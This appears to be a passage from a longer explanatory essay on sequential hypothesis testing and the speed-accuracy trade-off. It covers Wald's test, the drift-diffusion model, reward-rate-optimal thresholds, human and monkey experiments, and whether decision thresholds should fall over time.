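Wald conjectured that his sequential probability ratio test was optimal, and *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (Wald and Wolfowitz, 1948) proved it. Any other rule whose two error rates are no higher than the test's needs at least as many observations on average, whichever of the two hypotheses is true.

Surprisingly, no alarm that makes no more errors than the confidence threshold can detect fires sooner on average, even if it takes longer to stand down when there is no fire. This holds for every possible stopping rule, including fixed schedules, deadlines and thresholds that change over time. For the 80% sensor, no rule that errs at most 5.9% of the time in each direction can average fewer than 2.9 readings.

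The theorem concerns averages, though, so another rule can still be faster in a particular case or have a shorter worst case. It also applies to given error rates and does not determine how low they should be.

### The saving in continuous time

Formulas for the size of the saving are simplest when evidence arrives as a continuous stream. If observations come more and more often and each one carries less and less information, Wald's test turns into the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use to describe human and animal choices. The running total drifts toward the correct answer at an average rate A while noise of size c pushes it up and down, and the decision comes when it reaches +z or −z. Bogacz and colleagues give the error rate and the mean decision time:

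error rate = 1/(1 + exp(2Az/c²))

mean time = (z/A) × tanh(Az/c²)

The function tanh rises from 0 toward 1, so when errors are rare the mean time is close to z/A, the time the total would take without any noise. If the agent must instead answer at a fixed time T, it chooses whichever side the total is on, and

error rate = Φ(−(A/c)√T),

where Φ(y) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below y.

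When A and c both equal 1, a threshold of z = 1 gives an error rate of 11.9% and a mean time of 0.76. The fixed schedule needs T = 1.39 to reach the same error rate. For a 1% error rate, the threshold rule takes 2.25 on average and the fixed schedule takes 5.41.

| Error rate | Threshold z | Mean time with threshold | Fixed time | Saving | Runs that outlast the fixed time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
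| 20% | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 41% | 15% |
| 11.9% | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.39 | 45% | 13% |
| 5% | 1.47 | 1.32 | 2.71 | 51% | 9% |
| 1% | 2.30 | 2.25 | 5.41 | 58% | 4% |
| 0.1% | 3.45 | 3.45 | 9.55 | 64% | 1% |

A fixed schedule is slow because every run must last long enough for the unlucky ones to recover. At a 1% error rate, the threshold rule stops when the odds reach 99 to 1, while the typical run on the fixed schedule ends with odds of about 50,000 to 1, far more evidence than the decision needs. As errors become rarer, the log-likelihood ratio at the end of a typical fixed run approaches four times the threshold, so the fixed schedule's duration approaches four times the threshold rule's average.

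Doerks, Ekström and Wang (2026), in *The relative efficiency of sequential tests*, proved that when the two error rates are equal, a confidence threshold saves on average between 36% and 75% of the time a fixed schedule takes, and that the saving rises as the permitted error rate falls. The strength of the signal doesn't affect the saving, because a weaker signal makes both rules take longer by the same factor. The saving approaches 75% very slowly. Saving 70% requires an error rate of about 2 in 10 million, and saving 74% requires about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁰. In practice, a threshold saves about half the time or a little more.

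When one error is much worse than the other, the threshold rule can save far more time in one case than in the other. Suppose an alarm may miss one fire in 10,000 but may sound falsely 10% of the time. In the same continuous model, a fixed schedule needs 6.25 time units. If there is a fire, the threshold rule takes 1.15 on average, a saving of 82%, because sounding the alarm requires little evidence. Standing down requires much more, so the rule takes 3.98 on average when there is no fire and saves only 36%. Most suspicious moments are not fires, so the owner would mostly see the smaller saving. Doerks and colleagues show that when both error rates are tiny and very unequal, the saving in the slower of the two cases can shrink to almost nothing.

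### Repeated readings and weaker signals

The theorem and the formulas assume that the agent knows both hypotheses exactly, that it knows how informative each observation is, and that the observations are independent.

A threshold can lose more accuracy than a fixed schedule when the observations aren't independent. Suppose the alarm's sensor reports every reading twice. The first two readings then always agree, so the alarm stops after two and is right only 80% of the time instead of 94%. An alarm that always takes five readings gets three independent ones, and its majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. An alarm that accounted for the repetition would give each repeat a log-likelihood ratio of zero and wait for new information. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics notes that the inequalities behind Wald's bounds still hold for dependent observations if the likelihood ratio is calculated correctly,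 but the formulas for the average number of observations don't.

Misjudging the strength of the signal reduces the threshold rule's advantage less. Suppose the threshold and the schedule are both set to give 1% errors at a drift of 1, but the drift is really 0.5. The threshold rule then errs 9% of the time and takes 3.8 on average, while the schedule errs 12% of the time and still takes 5.41. The threshold rule does better on both counts because it takes longer when evidence builds up slowly. If the drift is 2, the threshold rule finishes in 1.15 on average, and the schedule still takes 5.41.

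### When the truth lies between the hypotheses

Most real problems have more than two possibilities. The Navy's better design might win 53% of rounds, or 51%, or the two designs might be equally good. If they are equal, the test ends only when one design gets 30 wins ahead by chance. This takes 900 rounds on average, which is still less than 1,000, but about a third of such tests run past 1,000 rounds, and one in a hundred runs past 3,500.

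At stricter error rates, a confidence threshold can take longer on average than a fixed schedule when there is no drift. In the drift-diffusion model, the threshold's mean time with no drift is z²/c². This is 5.28 for 1% errors, compared with 5.41 for the schedule, and 11.9 for 0.1% errors, compared with 9.55. The two times are equal at an error rate of about 0.8%.

Exact calculations for yes-or-no observations show the same pattern. *A computational approach to the Kiefer-Weiss problem* (Novikov, Novikov and Farkhshatov, 2021) compares tests that distinguish a success rate of 5% from one of 15% when the true rate is about 9%. At error rates of 1%, Wald's test takes 173 observations on average and the fixed sample takes 181. At error rates of 0.1%, Wald's test averages 388 observations and the fixed sample takes 322. One in a hundred runs of Wald's test then takes more than about 1,500.

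This doesn't contradict Wald and Wolfowitz, whose theorem covers only the cases where one of the two hypotheses is true. In 1957 Jack Kiefer and Lionel Weiss asked which test minimizes the worst-case average number of observations while keeping the error rates low at the two hypotheses. Novikov and colleagues computed that test for their example. With error rates of 0.1%, it averages 246 observations in the worst case and never takes more than 465.

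Gary Lorden found a simpler test that comes close. It uses a third value between the two hypotheses and runs two tests at once, one comparing the middle value with the lower hypothesis and the other comparing it with the upper one. As soon as either test rules out its hypothesis, the agent accepts the other hypothesis. If the truth is in the middle, evidence builds up against both hypotheses, so the test can't run for long.

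Stepanov and Novikov (2026), in *Separating Statistical Inference from Experimental Runtime*, simulated both tests 20,000 times for each of three true values. The measurements had a standard deviation of 1, and the hypotheses were averages of 0 and 0.5. The two tests had nearly the same error rates, a little under 4%. A fixed sample would need about 51 observations to match them.

| Test | Average if a hypothesis is true | Average if the truth is midway | Longest run, truth midway |
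|---|---|---|---|
| Wald's | 24 | 42 | 384 |
| Lorden's | 27 | 37 | 77 |

Lorden's test takes about three more observations when one of the hypotheses is true, but its longest run is a fifth as long. That makes the extra observations worthwhile for anyone who has to plan around the worst case.

Whether the worst case matters depends on the decision. Novikov and colleagues note that when the truth is at the worst point, the test chooses each answer about half the time, so it is no more useful than a coin flip. If the Navy's two designs are equally good, either choice is fine and every round is wasted. Wald's test therefore runs longest when more data is least useful. An agent that considered the value of information would stop much sooner, but Wald's bounds don't account for it because they assume that one of the two hypotheses is true.

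An agent could also want to keep its average number of observations within a limit for any data, including data that fit neither hypothesis nor anything in between. Fauss, Poor and Zoubir (2026), in *The Nonparametric Kiefer-Weiss Problem*, looked for the most accurate test that does this. If the stopping rule can't involve chance, the test has to stop by the limit on every possible sequence of data. Extra observations within the limit never reduce accuracy, so the best such rule is to use them all, which is a fixed schedule.

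A rule that can randomize does better. For example, a run with two observations left can stop with probability one half and otherwise continue with an allowance of four, which keeps the average at two. By choosing when to randomize, the test moves observations from runs where they help less to runs where they help more, and makes fewer errors than the fixed schedule with the same limit.

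## Which balance of speed and accuracy pays best, and do people find it?

Wald's test reaches a given error rate faster than any other rule, but it doesn't determine which error rate an agent should aim for. To choose one, the agent needs a goal that puts time and errors on the same scale. Researchers mostly use two such goals, Bayes risk and reward rate.

Bayes risk puts a price on time and a price on errors, and the agent minimises the expected total. Dividing by the price of time turns the total into

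mean decision time + q × error rate,

where q is the amount of time that an error is worth. If q is 3 seconds, the agent would wait up to 3 seconds longer to turn a certain error into a correct answer. The security program that added 0.5 to its loss for every scan was minimising a Bayes risk. This goal suits a single decision, provided someone can say what a delay and a mistake each cost.

Reward rate is the number of correct answers per unit of time. Gold and Shadlen proposed in 2002 that people and animals try to maximize it when they face one choice after another. An animal looking for food gains little by judging each patch correctly if doing so leaves time to inspect only three.

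Reward rate works like a Bayes risk in which the penalty for an error depends on the situation. If an agent earns a reward every 3 seconds on average, an error sets it back about 3 seconds, the time it takes to earn another reward, plus any extra delay that follows the error. An agent should therefore decide quickly when it has many other opportunities and more carefully when its next chance is far off.

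### The threshold that earns the most

The threshold that maximises reward rate depends on the quality of the evidence and how long the agent waits between choices. In the drift-diffusion model, the quality of the evidence is a = (A/c)², where A is the drift and c is the noise. From here on, z is the threshold divided by the drift, which is a time. The error rate is then 1/(1 + exp(2za)).

Let d be the delay after every answer, including the time it takes to see the next problem and press a key. Let D be d plus any extra delay after an error. Dividing the average length of a round by the chance of a correct answer gives the average time it takes to earn one reward, which simplifies to

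time per reward = d + z + (D − z) × exp(−2za).

The last factor, exp(−2za), is the number of errors for each correct answer. Raising the threshold makes z larger and this factor smaller. The total is lowest when the two effects balance, which happens when

exp(2za) − 1 = 2a(D − z).

Bogacz and colleagues showed in 2006 that exactly one threshold, z, satisfies this condition. The equation can't be solved for z with ordinary algebra, but a computer can find the value immediately.

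Suppose a is 1 per second and the agent waits 2 seconds between choices, with no extra delay after errors. The best threshold is then about 0.65. The agent decides in 0.37 seconds on average, errs 21% of the time and earns a reward every 3.0 seconds. If it guessed immediately, it would earn one every 4 seconds. With 10 seconds between choices, the best threshold rises to about 1.45 and the error rate falls to 5%. Each error now wastes a ten-second wait, so an extra second of thought is worthwhile.

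The delay after every answer affects the best threshold only through D. An agent that waits 2 seconds after a correct answer and 10 after an error should therefore use the same threshold, 1.45, as an agent that always waits 10 seconds, although the first agent earns rewards about three times as often.

The quality of the evidence has a less obvious effect. The table keeps the delay at 2 seconds and the noise c at 1, and gives the height the running total itself should reach.

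| Evidence quality a | Best height for the running total | Error rate | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 49.5% | 0.01 s |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 45% | 0.09 s |
| 1 | 0.65 | 21% | 0.37 s |
| 10 | 0.57 | 2.6% | 0.17 s |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.3% | 0.03 s |

The best threshold is low for nearly hopeless problems and for very easy ones, and highest in between. When the evidence is almost pure noise, looking longer hardly improves the odds of being right, so the agent should guess and move on. When the evidence is very clear, a small amount of accumulated evidence is already convincing. With the best threshold, decisions take longest when the error rate is about 18%, and they then last nearly a fifth of the delay D.

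By contrast, the confidence at which the agent stops rises steadily with the quality of the evidence, from 50.5% in the top row to 99.7% in the bottom one. An agent that maximises its reward rate therefore requires more confidence when it can become sure more quickly, instead of using one fixed threshold.

Small errors in setting the threshold barely reduce the reward rate. With a = 1 and a 2-second delay, any threshold between 0.4 and 1.0 earns at least 96% of the maximum. The error rate falls from 31% to 12% as the threshold rises across that range, so an agent that values accuracy for its own sake, even slightly, can set a higher threshold and lose very little reward.

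### Dots, asterisks and four predictions

Bogacz, Hu and colleagues (2010), in *Do humans produce the speed–accuracy trade-off that maximizes reward rate?*, tested the theory on 80 people, mostly Princeton students. Twenty watched a cloud of dots, 11% of which drifted left or right while the rest jumped at random, and pressed a key to report the direction. The other sixty saw a grid of a hundred cells and judged whether more than half contained asterisks. The easy grids had 40 or 60 asterisks and the difficult ones 47 or 53. Participants earned one cent for each correct answer, and the best earner in every group of twenty won $100. Each block of trials lasted a fixed time, so people who answered slowly completed fewer trials.

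The delay between an answer and the next problem was 0.5, 1 or 2 seconds, depending on the block. In a fourth condition it was 0.5 seconds, with 1.5 seconds added after an error. The team drew four predictions from the theory and compared them with the results for all participants and for those who earned the most.

| Prediction | All participants | Highest earners |
|---|---|---|
| Longer delays lead to higher thresholds | Held | Held |
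| A 2-second delay has the same effect as 0.5 seconds plus 1.5 after errors | Failed | Held |
| Thresholds equal the best ones | Related to the best ones, but too high | Held in seven of eight conditions |
| Decisions are longest at about 18% errors and shorter on either side | Right shape, but decisions too long | Held for the top 30% |

People adjusted in the right direction, but most waited too long. The lowest-earning tenth included some who took about ten times as long to decide as the other participants.

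The last column is weaker evidence than it looks. Earnings depend on how close a person's threshold is to the best one, so selecting the highest earners also selects people whose thresholds fit the theory, whatever they were aiming for. Bogacz and colleagues reply that the predictions also rely on the drift-diffusion model, and that a different way of processing the evidence would have had a different best threshold. The match therefore supports the model as a description of how these people decide, but it is weaker evidence about whether they were trying to maximise their reward rate.

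A parallel experiment by Simen and colleagues (2009), also with moving dots, collected far more data from each of its nine participants. According to *Learning to maximize reward rate*, its sessions had twelve relevant blocks of four minutes each. Participants raised their thresholds when the delay between choices grew. Their thresholds closely tracked the ones that would have earned the most, but were higher on average. They came closest to those thresholds when the delays were long, as *Optimal or not; depends on the task* notes, but even then they were slightly too cautious.

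### Practice, feedback and a default level of caution

People may need more than one session to find the best threshold. Balci, Simen and colleagues (2010), in *Acquisition of decision making criteria*, had 17 adults practise for 13 to 15 daily one-hour sessions. The share of dots moving together was 0%, 4%, 8%, 16% or 32%, and stayed the same for five minutes at a time. Each correct answer earned two cents, and the average gap between trials was one second.

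At first the participants decided much too slowly. After about five sessions, their decision times at the three clearest levels of motion were close to the best possible, and they earned about 98% of the maximum at those levels. Their accuracy hardly changed. They had become better at seeing the motion, which by itself would have reduced their errors, but they used the improvement to answer sooner.

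When the dots have no coherent motion, the best policy is to press a key as soon as they appear. Participants sometimes did this but never learned to do it consistently. They often kept looking, and they earned only 78% of the maximum, compared with 90% at 4% coherence. Nobody had told them that some blocks contained no signal, so they may have hoped to learn to see the motion.

Balci and colleagues also found signs that people used the same threshold for the three clearest levels. This lowered their reward rate very little, because the reward-rate curves are flat near their peaks. Finding the ideal threshold for each level would also have taken time, since people would have had to work out the quality of the evidence at the start of every block.

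People learn to set a good threshold faster when they get advice. Taylor, Brown and Evans (2025), in *People are at least as good at optimizing reward rate*, describe an earlier experiment by two of them in which people judged moving dots for 24 blocks of about a minute. Some learned only whether each answer was right, some also saw summaries of their performance, and some received guidance on how to improve. Those given guidance came close to the best threshold in less than half an hour but remained slightly too cautious.

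The 2025 study tested whether people do better when a block lasts a fixed time, as in most of these experiments, or a fixed number of trials. In theory, a fixed time should help, because going faster then visibly earns more points. In three experiments with 341 students, after those who scored below 60% were excluded, a fixed time gave no general advantage. Every group was too cautious but moved closer to the best threshold as the blocks went on. Taylor and colleagues point out that boredom or fatigue could also explain why people sped up.

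In two of the three experiments, each error added a second of waiting. The third removed that penalty, which lowers the best threshold, and the gap between the best threshold and the thresholds people used was wider. The experiments used different groups of students and partly different instructions, so removing the penalty may not fully explain the wider gap. But the result fits the suspicion that people bring a default level of caution to such tasks and change it only a little. If so, some earlier participants looked optimal because long delays had raised the best threshold to match theirs.

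### Watching the threshold directly

All these studies had to infer people's thresholds from their response times and errors. Kalburge, Dallstream and colleagues (2026), in *Human decision-makers terminate evidence accumulation using flexible decision rules*, showed the evidence on screen instead. A pigeon starts in the centre and moves toward one of two piles of seeds, with random steps in both directions, and the participant presses a key to say which pile it is heading for. The pigeon's position is the running total of the evidence, so the threshold is its position shortly before the keypress, to allow for the time it takes to press. Each block ended after 600 steps, which participants could spread over many quick decisions or a few slow ones.

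Sixty people played under three sets of rules, all with one coin for a correct answer. The best strategy was to guess almost immediately when errors cost nothing, and to wait for much stronger evidence when an error cost four coins. Participants raised their thresholds accordingly. Under the third set of rules, an error used up 30 steps instead of coins. The simulated reward rate was then nearly the same for a wide range of thresholds, and participants did not systematically change theirs. *Dissociable influences of reward and punishment on adaptive cognitive control* also reports that larger punishments raised people's thresholds, while larger rewards lowered them.

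Kalburge and colleagues conclude that people look for a good enough threshold and stop adjusting it once further changes would gain them little. The payment scheme may have encouraged this. Participants received a one-dollar bonus for each block in which they earned at least 80% of what an ideal player would have earned, so the bonus gave them no reason to try for more.

Participants with low thresholds under one set of rules also tended to have low thresholds under the next, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.63. These stable differences look like personal preferences for speed or accuracy. They can't come from some people seeing the evidence less clearly, because everyone could see it.

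Most comparisons of people with an ideal use the best constant threshold as the ideal. *Of monkeys and men* notes that these comparisons don't show how close people come to the best threshold when it can change during a decision.

### Why do people wait too long?

The simplest explanation is that people value being right in itself. Bogacz and colleagues modelled this by subtracting a penalty for each error, measured as a fraction of the reward for a correct answer. The best-fitting penalty was 0.14 for the top 30% of earners, 0.49 for the middle 60% and 0.98 for the bottom 10%. In the example with a = 1 and a 2-second delay, a penalty of 0.5 raises the best threshold from 0.65 to about 0.94. The higher threshold cuts errors from 21% to 13% and lowers the reward rate by less than 3%.

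If this is the reason, whether people are suboptimal depends partly on what the researcher counts as a reward. *Tuning the speed-accuracy trade-off to maximize reward rate in multisensory decision-making*, for example, describes an experiment without explicit rewards, and its calculations assume that each correct decision gives the participant an internal reward of one. For someone who also feels bad about errors, the best threshold is higher than those calculations give.

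People may instead misjudge time. Working out the reward rate requires knowing how long the delays are, and people estimate short intervals imprecisely. Balci's team tested this by asking the participants to reproduce a one-second interval many times. The variability of their attempts accounted for 45% of the differences in how far they were from the best decision times. Adding estimates of how much each person valued accuracy raised this to 88%, but the team had calculated those estimates from the deviations they were meant to explain, so the improvement was almost guaranteed. The timing test is independent evidence, but it included only 17 people, and the same test with intervals of 2, 4 and 8 seconds did not predict the deviations.

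People may also set their thresholds too high because they are unsure where the best one is. The reward rate falls faster below the best threshold than above it. With a = 1 and a 2-second delay, a threshold that is 0.5 too low reduces the reward rate by 14%, and one that is 0.5 too high reduces it by 7%. Someone who doesn't know exactly where the best threshold is should therefore aim somewhat above it. Poor timing is one source of this uncertainty, so the two explanations can work together.

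Other explanations are possible. A person who values the reward for the current answer more than later rewards will take more care over it. Some people may dislike answering at random. Someone who guesses without looking at the evidence also won't notice if it improves.

The effects of practice partly distinguish these explanations. Balci's team found that the apparent weight on accuracy was large in the first session, but by the last sessions it was indistinguishable from zero for the three clearer levels of motion. A fixed preference for accuracy wouldn't fade like that, although people might learn to care less about errors that carry no penalty. The effect of guidance suggests that many people don't know where the best threshold is, but ignorance doesn't seem to be the full explanation, because clear guidance didn't remove all the excess caution.

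Fitting curves to people's error rates and decision times has been less useful. In the 2010 data, a model in which people guard against timing errors fitted slightly better than one in which they value accuracy, but the difference is weak evidence. Taylor and colleagues still consider the cause unknown.

A more decisive experiment would reverse the asymmetry by making it worse to be slightly too slow than slightly too fast, for instance by taking away points for late answers. A person who plays safe should then start to answer too early, while a person who values accuracy should still answer too late.

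### From seconds to days

The formula would hold for decisions of any length, as long as evidence arrives at a steady rate and the agent faces similar choices one after another. For example, if a is 1 per day instead of 1 per second and the agent waits 10 days between choices, the best threshold still gives 5% errors, and the average decision takes 1.3 days.

Most long deliberation doesn't provide a steady stream of equally informative samples. Someone deciding whether to change careers might learn nothing for a month and then settle the question in one conversation. They also can't practise. The people in Balci's study reached their final thresholds after thousands of trials, each followed within a second or so by another, but a person who chooses a career once or twice never finds out how much they would have lost by setting a slightly higher threshold.

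The model begins to fail even for decisions that take only seconds. In the asterisk experiment, one participant reported counting the rows when a grid was hard to judge, and took up to 9.1 seconds to answer. Counting differs from averaging out noise for longer because it can settle the question outright, like the technician's search through the server logs. People who deliberate for hours have many such methods, and choosing among them can matter more than deciding when to stop. Bogacz and colleagues suggest that the model should fit simpler animals better than people, because those animals have fewer other strategies.

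The excess caution in these experiments is therefore weak evidence that people also deliberate too long over important decisions. The doctors also wanted far more confidence than their own estimates of harm justified, but they were weighing deaths from a drug against deaths from a disease, and no reward rate explains their choices. Showing that people deliberate too long over decisions that take days would require studying such decisions directly.

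The reasoning about opportunity cost applies beyond the tasks that have been measured. A manager who has one afternoon to decide on forty similar requests faces roughly the same problem as the students with their grids. It makes sense to decide quickly on requests that are obviously fine or that more reading won't clarify, and to spend most of the afternoon on those where a few more minutes would probably change the answer. If the manager has only one request and nothing else to do, the opportunity cost is lower and a longer look is worthwhile. Bayes risk is the better guide for a single choice with lasting consequences, such as whether to have an operation, because there are no later rounds in which to make up for a loss.

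## Should the threshold fall as time passes?

Wald's test uses the same threshold from the first observation to the last. This is right for the fire alarm with the 80% sensor. When its readings are tied, the odds of a fire are 1 to 1, as they were at the start, whether it has taken two readings or two hundred. The next reading will be as informative as the first and take as long, so the alarm has the same problem to solve and should use the same threshold.

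This argument assumes that the sensor's reliability is known and that each extra moment of waiting does the same harm. Often neither is true. A long tie may mean that the sensor is useless, and a deadline may be getting closer.

### A sensor that may be broken

Suppose the sensor is equally likely to be working or broken. A working sensor is right 80% of the time, while a broken one reports "fire" or "no fire" at random. Two readings in a row disagree 32% of the time if the sensor is working and 50% of the time if it is broken, so each pair that disagrees multiplies the odds that the sensor is broken by about 1.56. After four such pairs, the sensor has an 86% chance of being broken, and the next reading has only a 54% chance of being right, compared with 65% for the first.

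The same lead also becomes weaker evidence as time passes. Two "fire" readings at the start give a 75% probability of fire, but two that follow four tied pairs give only 58%.

If an error is as bad as taking 100 readings and the sensor is certain to be working, the best rule is to wait for a lead of three, however long that takes. If the sensor may be broken, the required lead should fall over time. The alarm should wait for a lead of three at first, accept a lead of two from the fourth reading, and go with whichever side is ahead at the ninth.

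| Readings so far | Score at which the alarm acts | Chance that it is right | Chance that the sensor is broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 to 0 | 83% | 32% |
| 4 | 3 to 1 | 71% | 53% |
| 6 | 4 to 2 | 66% | 64% |
| 8 | 5 to 3 | 62% | 74% |
| 9 | 5 to 4 | 54% | 86% |

The alarm should keep taking readings when they stand at two to none and its confidence is 75%, but it should act at three to one, even though its confidence is only 71%. By then there is reason to doubt that more readings will help.

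This rule is only slightly better than a constant lead of two, which has a combined penalty for errors and readings about 0.2% higher. One reason the difference is so small is that a constant lead already lets the alarm act on less confidence as ties accumulate. Holding the *confidence* constant would be much worse. In more than 40% of cases, an alarm that required 94% confidence would never finish, because a broken sensor's readings keep pulling the probability back toward 50%. Lewis's person who stays at 60% however long they think has the same problem.

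A constant threshold wastes more time when it is high. Reaching a lead of six takes about 10 readings on average with a working sensor and 36 with a broken one.

### Computing the best threshold

Drugowitsch, Moreno-Bote and colleagues (2012), in *The Cost of Accumulating Evidence in Perceptual Decision Making*, apply the backward induction of Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick to a grid of 500 confidence levels and time steps of 5 milliseconds. They work back from a time so late that the agent will surely have answered. At each point in the grid, they compare the expected reward for answering with the value of waiting. The value of waiting is the average value of the levels the agent might reach next, minus the cost of the step. The threshold at each time is the lowest confidence level at which answering is at least as good as waiting.

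For an agent that maximises its reward rate, the penalty for each step includes the rewards it could have earned elsewhere. Those rewards depend on the threshold the calculation is meant to find. Drugowitsch and colleagues therefore guess the reward rate, solve the grid, and correct the guess until it agrees with the solution.

If every problem is equally hard and the penalty per unit of time is constant, the threshold stays flat. If difficulty varies between problems, the required confidence falls toward 50% over time, even with a constant penalty. It falls faster when the problems are harder overall and when the next problem comes sooner.

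Malhotra, Leslie and colleagues (2017), in *Time-varying decision boundaries*, looked for the simplest conditions under which the threshold changes over time. In their example, a financial adviser watches an asset's price go up or down and must recommend buying or selling. If every price moves in its true direction 70% of the time, and the wait between assets lasts as long as 150 observations, the adviser should always wait until one direction leads by five moves. If half of the assets move at random instead, the adviser should start with a lead of four and let it shrink until the 44th observation, when any answer is better than waiting. The adviser faces no deadline or fee for observing, and loses only time that could go to the next asset.

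The best lead doesn't always shrink. If the harder assets move in their true direction 60% of the time instead of at random, it stays the same for at least the first 50 observations. If the easy assets move in their true direction 95% of the time and the hard ones 60%, it rises from four to six. After a long tie, the asset is probably a hard one, and a hard asset with a real trend needs a larger lead to be convincing. But the adviser's confidence when answering still falls, because a lead of six on a hard asset is less convincing than a lead of four on an easy one.

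Time can also show that a choice matters less. Someone who has compared two houses for weeks without a preference has learned that the houses are probably about equally good. The economists Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki analysed this case in 2018, and Bhui (2019), in *Testing Optimal Timing in Value-Linked Decision Making*, gives their approximate formula for the threshold:

b(t) = 1 / (2c(1/s² + t/n²))

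The threshold starts high when the values of the options vary widely, so people should take longer over houses than over lunch. If s is how widely the values vary and n is the noise in the evidence, the threshold halves by time t = n²/s² and then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t. It falls faster when the evidence is clear, because a clear signal would already have revealed any large difference between the options. If the same amount were at stake however close the options were, the threshold would fall more slowly, in proportion to 1/√t.

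### Deadlines, certain and uncertain

Suppose the alarm's sensor is working properly again, but the alarm must decide within ten readings. While three or more readings are left, it should wait for a lead of three, just as it would with no limit. With two readings left, a lead of two is enough, and with one left, any lead is enough. In both cases the remaining readings could at most bring the score back to a tie, so they can't make the other decision better.

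Frazier and Yu, in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, proved that the threshold also falls when the agent doesn't know exactly when the deadline will come. Their proof uses the fact that an agent with more time left can copy any plan available to an agent with less, so waiting is worth at least as much to it. If waiting is worthwhile at some level of confidence, it was therefore also worthwhile at that level earlier, and the range of confidence in which the agent should wait can only narrow over time.

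The threshold should fall earlier when the deadline is uncertain. In Frazier and Yu's simulations, each observation was right 55% of the time and the deadline came after 40 observations on average. The more the deadline varied, the sooner the threshold dropped, because it could arrive earlier. Raising the penalty for missing the deadline also made the threshold drop sooner, but only in proportion to the logarithm of the penalty. The theory predicts that people with a poor sense of time should answer earlier and make more errors under time pressure.

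The proof works only if missing the deadline is at least as bad as guessing. Otherwise an agent that is still unsure may prefer to let the time run out. The risk that the deadline is about to arrive must also never fall as time passes. It does fall for someone whose lift home will come either at noon or not until evening, who should hurry at first but can take more time if the lift hasn't come at noon.

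If the risk of running out of time is the same at every moment, the threshold should be lower than it would be without that risk, but it should stay constant. Suppose that at each reading there is a 2% chance that it becomes too late to act, and that being too late is as bad as an error. The alarm should then wait for a lead of two instead of three at every reading. Frazier and Yu state that the upper and lower thresholds must eventually meet if the deadline is certain to come, but under this constant risk the deadline is certain to come eventually and the thresholds never meet.

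### Do people and monkeys lower their thresholds?

Monkeys often seem to lower their threshold as time passes. Drugowitsch and colleagues fitted their model to two monkeys and six people who judged the direction of moving dots, with a mixture of strong, weak and entirely random motion. A threshold that could change over time described the response times of all eight better than a constant one, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. The team then worked backward to find the cost of time that would make each threshold optimal. This cost was roughly constant at first and then rose. The inference assumes that the subjects behaved optimally, so any impatience beyond what the mixture of difficulties justifies shows up as a rising cost.

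Recordings from monkeys' brains also suggest that the threshold effectively falls over time. According to the review *Bridging Neural and Computational Viewpoints on Perceptual Decision-Making*, the activity of cells that track the evidence for each direction of motion includes a component that grows with time regardless of the evidence, and grows faster under pressure to decide quickly. This component, which neuroscientists call an urgency signal, pushes the running total for both answers toward the threshold, which has the same effect as lowering the threshold.

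The evidence that thresholds fall is weaker for people than for monkeys. *Revisiting the evidence for collapsing boundaries and urgency signals in perceptual decision-making* (Hawkins, Forstmann and colleagues, 2015) compared constant and falling thresholds on a large collection of data from humans and monkeys in three kinds of task. Constant thresholds fitted better overall, though the result depended on the task and how much the subjects had practised. *Comparing fixed and collapsing boundary versions of the diffusion model* (Voskuilen, Ratcliff and Smith, 2016) reached the same conclusion for six experiments with people. Practice may explain part of the difference between the species. According to *Dissociation between area TE and rhinal cortex in accuracy vs. speed*, a study of monkeys, earlier work suggests that falling thresholds are more likely when subjects are very experienced in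 a task, and laboratory monkeys usually train for far longer than human volunteers.

Bhui tested people in a setting where theory predicts a clear fall in the threshold. Twenty-three Caltech students watched dots moving left and right at the same time and were paid according to how many moved in the direction they chose. With 30 dots moving left and 20 right, "left" earned 6 cents and "right" earned 4, so little was at stake when a trial was hard to judge. A falling threshold fit 21 of the 23 students better than a constant one, and for 16 of them the best model was the one based on Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki's formula.

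Bhui's constant-threshold model predicted average response times and accuracy about as well as the other models did, but it was wrong about the slowest responses. When the two groups of dots were nearly equal, it predicted a long tail of very slow answers, though the students gave few of them. They cut their deliberation short, as they would with a falling threshold.

Kira, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025), in *Incorporation of a Cost of Deliberation Time in Perceptual Decision Making*, made slow answers riskier midway through an experiment without telling the participants. Four people judged moving dots for thousands of trials. The computer then began to cancel about 10% of trials if no answer had come by a random moment, and made each cancellation look as if the participant had moved their eyes. The participants became faster and less accurate. Kira and colleagues inferred the threshold from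 the response times without assuming its shape. In all four people it fell as a decision went on, even before the change, and it fell more steeply afterwards. The shape differed from person to person, and a study of four highly practised people can't show how common such adjustments are.

Kalburge and colleagues' pigeon task shows the evidence on the screen, so no such inference is needed. When the quality of the evidence changed unpredictably from one decision to the next, people used nearly the same threshold for good and poor evidence and barely lowered it as time passed. When the quality changed at a predictable moment within each decision, they moved their thresholds partway toward the level that earned the most, although the relationship was weak. These participants had little practice. Malhotra and colleagues also showed people each piece of evidence, and found that they changed the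 slope of their thresholds in the direction that earned more.

### Why response times rarely settle the question

*Overcoming Indecision by Changing the Decision Boundary* notes that when researchers cannot observe the evidence, as in most experiments, they can use response times and accuracy to distinguish the two kinds of threshold only indirectly, by fitting both models and comparing the results.

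In the fire alarm example, a falling threshold performs almost the same as a constant one. Two alarms have sensors with an even chance of being broken. One always waits for a lead of two, and the other waits for a lead of two for six readings and then accepts a lead of one. They behave identically in the 92% of runs that finish by the sixth reading. Over all runs, the constant alarm takes 3.5 readings on average and is right 72.1% of the time, while the other takes 3.3 and is right 71.8% of the time. They would behave differently in only about 16 of 200 trials, the number each of Bhui's students completed.

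Slow answers are less accurate under both rules. The constant alarm is right 75% of the time when it stops after two readings and 62% when it stops after eight, because the long runs come mostly from broken sensors. So researchers can't conclude that the threshold fell just because accuracy falls with time, as Bhui found it did at about one percentage point per second. They have to look for a shortage of slow answers, but slow answers are rare, and a lapse of attention can easily distort the count.

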